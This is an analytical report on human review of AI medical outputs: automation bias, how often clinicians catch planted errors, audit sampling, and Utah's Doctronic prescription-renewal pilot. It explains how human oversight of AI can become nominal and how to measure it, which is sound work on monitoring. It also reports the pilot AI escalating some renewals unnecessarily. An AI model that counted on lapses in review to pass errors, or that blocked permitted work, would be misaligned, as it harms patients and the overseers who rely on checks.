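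These inputs are illustrative, and each service has to measure its own. The error rate could well be higher than 2% for difficult questions. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with 100 invented messages to cancer doctors, in which about 7% of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Improving the model can reduce the errors that reach users as much as improving the reviewers can. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the developer can still reduce the number reaching users to 40 by cutting the model's error rate from 2% to about 0.6%. This is a fair argument for spending money on the model instead of on clinicians, particularly as a better model also protects users whose answers nobody reviews. But reviewers may catch less than 30% of errors as the model improves, because people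 have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers add, as some doctors did when they edited AMIE's diagnoses. If reviewers make 0.5% of the 9,800 correct outputs wrong, they add 49 errors, which offsets most of the 60 they stop at a 30% detection rate.

### Why a competent doctor approves a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting errors. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. The doctor with the potassium message may make both errors, since he accepts the advice to wait and doesn't look for the patient's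 tablets because the draft doesn't mention them.

Limited attention explains much of this. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military shows that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. Doctors with a long queue will naturally save their effort for cases that look difficult, which well-organised drafts rarely do.

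Harmful errors may also be too rare to keep a reviewer alert. A doctor who spends two minutes on each case reviews 240 cases in an eight-hour day. If 2% of the drafts contained harmful errors, she would see about five a day, but at 0.1% she would see about one every four days. She would learn from nearly every case that the drafts are fine. Improving the model can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, though each service would have to measure by how much.

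It is less certain that fluent language misleads doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but says the studies it identified had not tested it directly. In an experiment in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. The physicians' results are encouraging for clinician review, but the laypeople's results mean users are unlikely to notice a fluent mistake that a reviewer has missed.

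Missing context is a more serious problem for remote review. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, and a doctor who has never met the patient can verify little beyond what is on the screen. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) suggests which errors get through as a result. It used software to count errors in AI-drafted replies and found 0.27 per draft among those that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 in the comparison group. But the errors in the used drafts more often involved subtle clinical reasoning, such as failing to escalate a case. Clinicians seem to have filtered out many bad drafts but let through some with the kind of error that would hurt the woman with high potassium.

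Pay and targets can make all of this worse. Suppose a doctor earns $4 per case (an invented rate). If she approves each draft after 30 seconds, she earns $480 an hour. If she takes five minutes to reject a draft, check the drug list and write a new message, she earns $48 an hour. A target for cases per hour creates similar pressure, even on a fixed salary. Experts may also worry about being blamed. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says they may have to defend overruling the AI if that turns out to be a mistake, and so may see agreement as less risky.

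### What happened when researchers supplied wrong advice

In the experiment most like a consumer service's review, Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and planted errors in some of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They noticed missing facts about as often as false statements. The 30% detection rate in the calculation above is therefore realistic, at least for a simulation.

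Doctors can do even worse after a system has earned their trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
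|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Its error rate of 30% was also far higher than any service should tolerate.

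Other simulations had similar results. In a study cited by *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 healthcare professionals diagnosed significantly less accurately with wrong AI advice than without it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that language models can have this effect too, based on a randomised trial with physicians. *Trust or Verify?*, a protocol for a trial with 50 physicians, describes a careful way to measure the bias. All the physicians first learn how to evaluate a language model's output, so the trial measures the bias that remains after training. Graders who don't know each physician's group then score the answers for uncritical acceptance of wrong information.

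There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, looked for signs that physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments. Software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't. The two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also didn't differ significantly. But the analysis didn't count how many of PreA's mistakes the physicians caught.

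The experiments with wrong advice were all simulations in which professionals used tools meant for clinicians. Reviewers for a consumer service usually know less about the patient and can't examine her, so they might catch fewer errors. They might also catch more because, unlike participants in a simulation, they are responsible for what they approve. A service therefore can't assume its reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in these studies.

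### Whether reviewers lose the skill to disagree

Reviewers who read AI drafts all day may get out of practice at forming their own judgements. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it for only some examinations.

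*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results, which appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In the three months before the tool arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it has several other possible explanations.

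Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who also commented for the Science Media Centre, notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that someone with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou adds that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors also didn't find fewer advanced adenomas per examination, although these were rare in both periods.

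A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after they stopped.

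The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a moderate loss. Among experienced doctors, the detection rate went from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% afterward, and the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%.

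Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years either, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a decline.

A reviewer for a consumer service is in much the same position as the Polish doctors, because both continue to work with AI. Whether a reviewer has lost the skill of judging a potassium result or only the habit makes little difference to the user. A service could give each reviewer a few cases a week without an AI draft, which would keep both in use. This is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies did not test it, and searching a bowel for polyps is quite different from reading a message.

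### What to show the reviewer

Reviewers who record their own judgement before seeing the draft can compare the two. In the potassium case, the screen could show the result, the drug list and earlier kidney tests, and the reviewer would enter how soon the woman needs care before seeing the drafted message. If the reviewer enters "today" and the drafted advice is to wait for her next appointment, the software can hold the message until someone resolves the difference.

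The evidence for this order is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. People also abandon correct judgements they have already made. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image and then saw advice from AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across a 25% threshold, which corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

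Committing first takes extra time, so it probably suits medicine changes and risky reassurance better than routine explanations. Regardless of these trials' results, it also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the AI could influence her.

Showing clinicians the sources for an AI draft can help or mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its citations and could change their own answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

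| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so the two columns may differ in other ways, such as how hard the questions were. The counts of wrong AI answers are also small. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a list of references as a safety feature.

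The patient's own data are more useful than references. A guideline might correctly state that a slightly raised potassium level is common, making the dangerous message look well supported, while the drug list would show why this patient is different. The screen should put her medicines, kidney tests and symptoms next to the sentence that tells her to wait. Fox and colleagues cite a figure of 50.4% for the share of omissions found with the source alongside, so about half would still be missed.

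Highlighting uncertainty has the most direct experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 physicians who had AI training. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians were in a control group that saw only the recommendations.

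The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a medical benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial can't show whether the benchmark score or the traffic light made the difference, and it measured the quality of reasoning, not the share of errors caught. Half the recommendations were wrong, so the warning colours had far more chances to help than they would in a real queue. A traffic light based on other models is still better than relying on the chatbot's own confidence, which failed to flag mistakes in the psychiatric test described earlier. But different models can make the same mistake, and a reviewer may check a wrong answer less closely if it is marked green. A service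 that uses these colours should track how many errors reviewers miss in answers marked green.

Explanations of the AI's reasoning are not enough to ensure that clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

The way reviewers correct a draft also matters. In Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the AI what to change. Direct editing was precise but took more work than giving instructions, which introduced errors. Reviewers who give instructions therefore need to read the rewritten message before it goes out.

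### How to organise the reviewer's work

A service can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding cases with known errors to their queue, much as airports add images of weapons to luggage scans. The software must block every test case from reaching a user, even if reviewers miss the error. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 22% and 40%. Catching 120 of 400 narrows the probable range to between 26% and 35%.

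The planted errors should resemble the ones that audits find, including omissions, because a reviewer who spots an absurd dose may still miss that the model never asked about tablets. Five test cases in a day of 240 would take a doctor ten minutes and ensure that she regularly sees errors, even if the model rarely makes them. This could plausibly keep her alert, but none of the experiments described here tested it. Even if it doesn't, the test cases are worth including because they measure how many of the planted errors she catches.

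Capping reviewers' workload may also help, but the evidence is only indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often experts followed wrong advice (about 7% of assessments), but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. The researchers had too little data for a formal test. Utah's draft definition of meaningful review doesn't specify how many outputs are too many. A service could find its own limit by planting errors and lowering the number of cases per hour until further reductions no longer help reviewers catch more of them.

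A cap quickly becomes a staffing problem. If clinicians can review carefully for six hours a day, the 333 hours in the earlier example require 56 of them. At four minutes per output, the service would need 111. Companies shouldn't assume that AI drafts will save enough time to make up for this:

- TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply in a study at NYU.
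- Hu and colleagues describe a live study in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. In another, the time didn't change but clinicians reported less exhaustion.
- Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on an analysis of 146,000 conversations, warns that physicians may spend more time editing a reply than they would have spent writing it.

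A second reviewer catches some of the errors the first one misses. If each independently detects 30% of errors, both will miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so 98 of the 200 errors in the example would reach users instead of 140. Reviewing every output twice would double the clinician hours. If the riskiest 1,000 outputs contain half the harmful errors, giving only those a second review would reduce the number reaching users from 140 to 119 and add 33 hours. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both reviewers see the same persuasive draft and the same incomplete record. A second reviewer should therefore not know that a colleague has already approved the case. This is plausible for consumer services but untested in the experiments described here.

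Software is a much cheaper second reader, but it is weak at detecting missing facts, where human reviewers most need help. In a vendor preprint, Fox and colleagues tested language models that check clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. They gave each model a sound note and a flawed copy and recorded how often it scored the flawed one lower, which would happen half the time by chance. The models did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

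The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound notes. A human reviewer could work from a similar list of the drugs, kidney function, earlier results and symptoms that the message has to take into account. Fox and colleagues tested the idea on software, so its value to doctors is plausible but unproven.

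Finally, reviewers need to be able to reject an output without penalty. A service can pay them by the hour, set no target for approvals, and make a rejection as quick to record as an approval. It can also have someone else rewrite rejected drafts so that the reviewer doesn't fall behind. Reviewers should also be able to pause a whole category of output, because a doctor who sees three messages in one morning that don't account for a drug list has probably found a fault that affects many more people. These measures follow from the incentives described above, but none of the experiments here varied how reviewers were paid or judged, so the idea that these measures would improve error detection is also plausible but untested.

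### Signs that the review is nominal

Clinician review can become a formality without anyone deciding it should. Four patterns in a service's logs should raise suspicion that this has happened, although each can have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve almost everything | The model is almost always right | Count how many planted errors they stop |
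| Reviews take a few seconds | The outputs are very short | Compare the time with how long the text and record take to read |
| Nobody edits anything | The outputs leave little to edit, as with a renewal | Have a second clinician read a sample of unedited outputs |
| Nobody rejects anything | The service has handled too few cases | Compare rejections with the error rate found in audits |

The approval rate is the easiest of these figures to publish and the least informative. If 2% of outputs contain errors, reviewers who caught every error and rejected nothing else would approve 98% of outputs. Reviewers who caught 30% of the errors would approve 99.4%, and reviewers who never looked would approve 100%. A company could truthfully advertise that doctors agree with its AI more than 99% of the time, whether the software was excellent or the doctors were inattentive. Agreement rates from the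 Utah pilots have the same weakness.

Having no rejections is more informative when there are enough cases. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, no rejections in 1,000 cases means the true rejection rate is probably below 0.3%. If audits show that 2% of outputs contain a harmful error, reviewers are probably rejecting fewer than 15% of those outputs. They might be correcting others by editing, so the service should count substantive corrections together with rejections.

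Review times need a realistic minimum. At 250 words a minute, a 300-word message takes more than a minute to read, not counting the time to look at test results. If doctors approve half of such messages within 15 seconds, they are not reading that half. Averages can hide this, because one case left open over lunch offsets many approved in five seconds.

Pilots offer a rough standard for how much editing to expect. In one live study that Hu and colleagues describe, clinicians used only 2.6% of AI drafts with little or no editing, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafts almost always needed changes before sending. Drafts from newer models may need fewer corrections, and doctors may edit more heavily when a message goes out under their own name. But if the doctors at a consumer service send nearly all its messages unchanged, the company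 should find out why. It should also check what the edits change, since a doctor could soften the greeting and still let the woman with high potassium wait for her next appointment.

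## Reducing review as evidence builds up: the Utah prescription pilots

Utah's contract with Doctronic, the company whose chatbot renews prescriptions, sets out how physicians can review less of the chatbot's work if it does well. Physicians approve every renewal at first, then check renewals after they go out, and finally read only a sample. The contract and the first results are public, so outsiders can judge whether the evidence supports each step.

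### What Doctronic's AI may renew

Utah and the company Doctronic signed their agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's document is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain professional rules against the company for 12 months. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

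The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement lists 192 medicines, including atorvastatin for cholesterol and sertraline for depression, and rules out controlled substances. The list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine lab monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

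Despite the lab-monitoring exclusion, the list includes lisinopril, losartan and spironolactone. All three can raise potassium, and doctors commonly check potassium and kidney function in patients who take them. The woman with a potassium level of 5.6 could therefore ask Doctronic to renew the tablets that may have raised it.

She would first prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle or its label. The AI would compare the photo with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have dispensed. It would then ask about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and whether she had completed the usual lab tests. It would have to escalate the request to a physician if the records conflicted, the case was too complex or her answers suggested a complication. She could also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist would see that the renewal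 came from an AI and could send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

The main weakness is that the decision may rest on incomplete information. According to the memo, a full health record may contain recent lab values, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a note that a doctor has stopped the drug. Pharmacy records don't reliably show any of these. If the woman doesn't mention her potassium result, it may never reach the AI or the physician who reviews its recommendation.

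The office considered requiring access to patients' health records. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to connect their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they declined. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help. That is a fair reason for the softer rule, but the memo also concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats.

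The signed agreement has no insurance clause. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* now says that companies in its pilots must buy insurance against AI-related malpractice, or self-insure, before they enrol a patient. Doctronic had already bought a policy that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January.

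### When physicians review in each phase

| Phase | Patients, under the signed agreement | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal | Before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Only Phase 1 involves review before release, and only Phase 1 could meet the definition of meaningful review in Utah's draft bill. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check 10% of cases in Phase 2, but the agreement requires physicians to check them all and sets no deadline. A physician who checks within the hour could stop a dangerous renewal before the patient collects it, but by the end of the month the patient could have taken most of the tablets.

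The state has since changed the rule for leaving Phase 1. According to its FAQ, the original rule moved the pilot forward after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve each move. Press reports since January had described a separate count for each group, which explains why published accounts conflict.

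The FAQ says clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate, and that a missed benchmark "stops the advance". Doctronic's signed agreement names several measures of performance, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them, so an outsider can't tell what result would have counted as failure.

The pilot was still in Phase 1 in August. In October, the office explained the new rule in its FAQ but didn't mention any group that had met it. The first 12-month term ended that month, and continuing the pilot required a new decision by the state.

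### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

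| What the AI did | What the physician concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | More information needed, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | AI was too cautious | 87 |

The 65 requests in the second row matter most for the next phase. Without review before release, those patients would have received their medicine before anyone asked for the missing information, though many would probably have been fine.

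The percentages are less certain than they look. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. In a hypothetical sample of 100 recommendations, 91% agreement would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%.

The results also include a more favorable figure, which counts a second physician's opinion when the first wanted more information. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals, leaving about 22 of the 720 in which neither did. The second opinion is useful because doctors often disagree about renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, says the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

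But reviewing only the disputed cases a second time can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also read the 655 renewals that the first one approved and had questioned 5% of them, about 33 more renewals would have been in doubt. To compare the AI with doctors fairly, two physicians should judge the same random sample without seeing each other's answers or the AI's.

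The 87 overcautious escalations delayed patients, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning might also remove escalations that patients need. If it removed half of the unnecessary escalations and 5% of the 193 appropriate ones, about 43 patients would avoid a delay, but about 10 who needed a doctor would no longer reach one. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

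Supporters often cite a much higher figure, a 99.2% match with doctors in 500 cases. This is the company's own result from before the pilot. According to the company's proposal to the state, the figure refers to treatment plans, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. None of the cases tested renewals. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study compared the AI with clinicians in urgent-care telehealth visits. These visits start with a new complaint, whereas a safe renewal depends on noticing what has changed since the last prescription.

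### Why agreement does not establish safety

If the woman with high potassium doesn't mention her blood test, and the physician approves the renewal from the same incomplete history, the renewal counts as a success in the pilot. The state's 91% figure doesn't reflect this error because it measures whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. Automation bias could inflate the figure further, because the physicians judged requests after the AI had made a recommendation.

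The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly objected in a letter to the licensing board that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the tool misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or does worse for underserved groups.

The published results don't show what happened to patients after a renewal. To find out, the pilot would need to follow them and count at least:

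- hospital and emergency visits that the medicine could have caused;
- renewals of a drug that another doctor had already stopped;
- overdue blood tests, and abnormal results that nobody acted on;
- days without medicine, including after a refusal or an escalation;
- visits to a doctor over the following year.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Its status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is mildly reassuring, but the risk rating covers only cases in which the AI and a physician disagreed. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient hospitalized with a dangerous heart rhythm may not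 think to tell the company that renewed her prescription.

In the same note, the office admits that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits either. Measuring both would require a comparison with patients who renew in the usual way. If 2% of those patients went to hospital within 90 days (an invented rate), researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. That is many more than the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, but a service that hopes to operate nationally could enroll that many.

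### What 250 clean cases can show

Even with perfect reviewers, 250 cases are too few to rule out serious errors at a rate that would matter. If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of renewals, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is roughly

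*p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

This is the rule of three, the source of the 3 ÷ *n* limits used earlier for vignettes and rejections. With no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors, or about 4,700 if reviewers find one.

| Clean cases | Highest plausible rate of serious error | Patients per 100,000 renewals |
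|---|---|---|
| 250 (the Phase 1 threshold) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (Phases 1 and 2 together) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

Real reviews provide weaker evidence than this table suggests, because a case also looks clean when the physician misses an error. If reviewers detect a share *d* of serious errors, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). At the 30% detection rate from the earlier examples, 250 apparently clean cases are consistent with a true rate of up to 4%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 10,000 such cases. A company should use planted errors to measure its reviewers' detection rate before it treats their approvals as evidence.

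The state's decision to count each class of medicine separately was an improvement. The agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If the original 250 cases had been spread evenly, each class would have had about 28, and even with no errors, the true error rate in any one class could still have been as high as 10%. With 250 error-free cases per class, that limit falls to 1.2%.

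The classes are still broad. The cardiovascular class includes both atorvastatin, which is fairly low-risk, and spironolactone, which is riskier. If only five of the class's 250 renewals were for spironolactone, finding no errors would provide almost no evidence about that drug's safety, because an error rate of 45% would still be possible. Grouping medicines by the harm a wrong renewal could do, rather than by the part of the body they treat, would make the count more informative.

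Cases from the same patient aren't fully independent either. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. The signed agreement counted patients, but the new rule counts prescriptions, so 250 prescriptions might come from far fewer than 250 people.

Larger samples are affordable. Reviewing 3,000 cases in each of nine classes would take 900 hours at two minutes a case, or $135,000 for physicians paid $150 an hour. Not every patient would have to wait, because reviews in Phase 2 count towards the total. For a vitamin D supplement, 250 checks before release and a few hundred afterwards would be plenty. For spironolactone, physicians should review all 3,000 cases before release.

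### How to size and draw an audit sample

In Phase 3, physicians would read 5–10% of renewals each month. What this audit can detect depends on the number of cases they read, not the percentage. A 5% sample is 1,000 cases in a group with 20,000 renewals a month, but only 10 in a group with 200. If physicians found no errors in a month's sample, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3% in the larger group and 26% in the smaller one.

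The service should instead choose the error rate it needs to rule out and calculate how many cases to review. If the true rate of serious errors has risen to 1%, reviewers who catch every such error have a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 cases. If they catch only half, they need 600 cases for the same chance. Groups with fewer renewals than the required sample should stay under full review, which will take little time because they are small. The service can combine results from several months only if the model, its instructions and the list of medicines haven't changed.

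Software should draw the sample at random from all completed renewals, after the decisions are final, and an outside party should control the draw. If the company picks the cases, or the AI is told which ones auditors will read, the sample no longer represents the rest. Auditors should also sample refusals, since a patient wrongly refused a renewal can run out of tablets.

Auditing a larger share of renewals for risky medicines makes sense, but the overall error rate then has to be corrected for it. Suppose a service handles 1,000 high-risk and 9,000 low-risk renewals a month, and auditors read 300 of each. They find six errors among the high-risk cases and none among the others. The error rate in the sample is 1%, but the estimate for the whole service is 20 errors in 10,000 renewals, or 0.2%. Reporting only the 0.2% would hide the more useful result that one in 50 high-risk renewals was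 wrong.

Auditors also need information that the AI didn't have. For a small part of the sample, they could call the patient a month later and request her latest blood results from her clinic. This costs far more than rereading a transcript, but only this part of the audit could find the woman's potassium result.

### The licensing board's objection and the state's answer

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that every refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making". It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

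The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't answer the board's larger objection, which applies to the phases when no physician approves a renewal first.

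Other doctors also object mainly to those phases. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that AI without physician input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the outlet the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, which requires a clinician to work out whether the drug is responsible. Drug Topics (2026) points out that the AI can't take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, although a pharmacist can.

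Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, raised different concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, and at that time nobody planned an independent evaluation. She also noted that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check for other health problems, so easier renewals could mean that a patient misses their only visit of the year. TechTarget reports her warning about "scope creep", in which a company considerably changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectables such as GLP-1 drugs, though a clean record with tablets would be weak evidence about those.

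One argument for the pilot is that delays in getting prescriptions already harm patients. The state's memo cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the US. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and risks a stroke. A $4 online renewal could help that person. But people also miss doses because they forget or dislike the side effects, and the pilot hasn't yet measured how many missed doses it prevents.

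The state's better argument compares the AI with ordinary rather than ideal practice. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with little time for each patient's records. If the AI asks more questions than that doctor does, it could be safer despite being imperfect. According to the memo, the comparison has limits because a pharmacist at least sees the customer and may know her. Becker's reported that Oskowitz called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a much stronger claim that none of the published data support.

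Neither side has said much about the extra benefit of removing the doctor. If a patient can't get an appointment for three weeks, an online service whose physician approves the renewal within a day already saves her nearly all of that wait. Dropping the approval saves the company the cost of the review and saves her up to a day more, which could matter if she has already run out of medication. But the deaths linked to missed medication are mostly an argument for easier renewals, and only slightly for unreviewed ones.

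The criticism changed the pilot. In May the office proposed that Doctronic delete its malpractice disclaimer and stop renewing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician after about 90 days and have current lab results on file. Those taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office did not propose this test for spironolactone, though the same reasoning applies to it. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, have since come off the list.

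### The pilots announced in October 2026

On 5 October the state announced three more clinical pilots, and two of them go beyond renewals.

| Company | What the AI may do | Review at the start |
|---|---|---|
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, from a list of about 148 drugs | A licensed prescriber approves each refill |
| Nolla Health | Grade acne from photographs and prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate cases | Two physicians review each prescription before it goes out |
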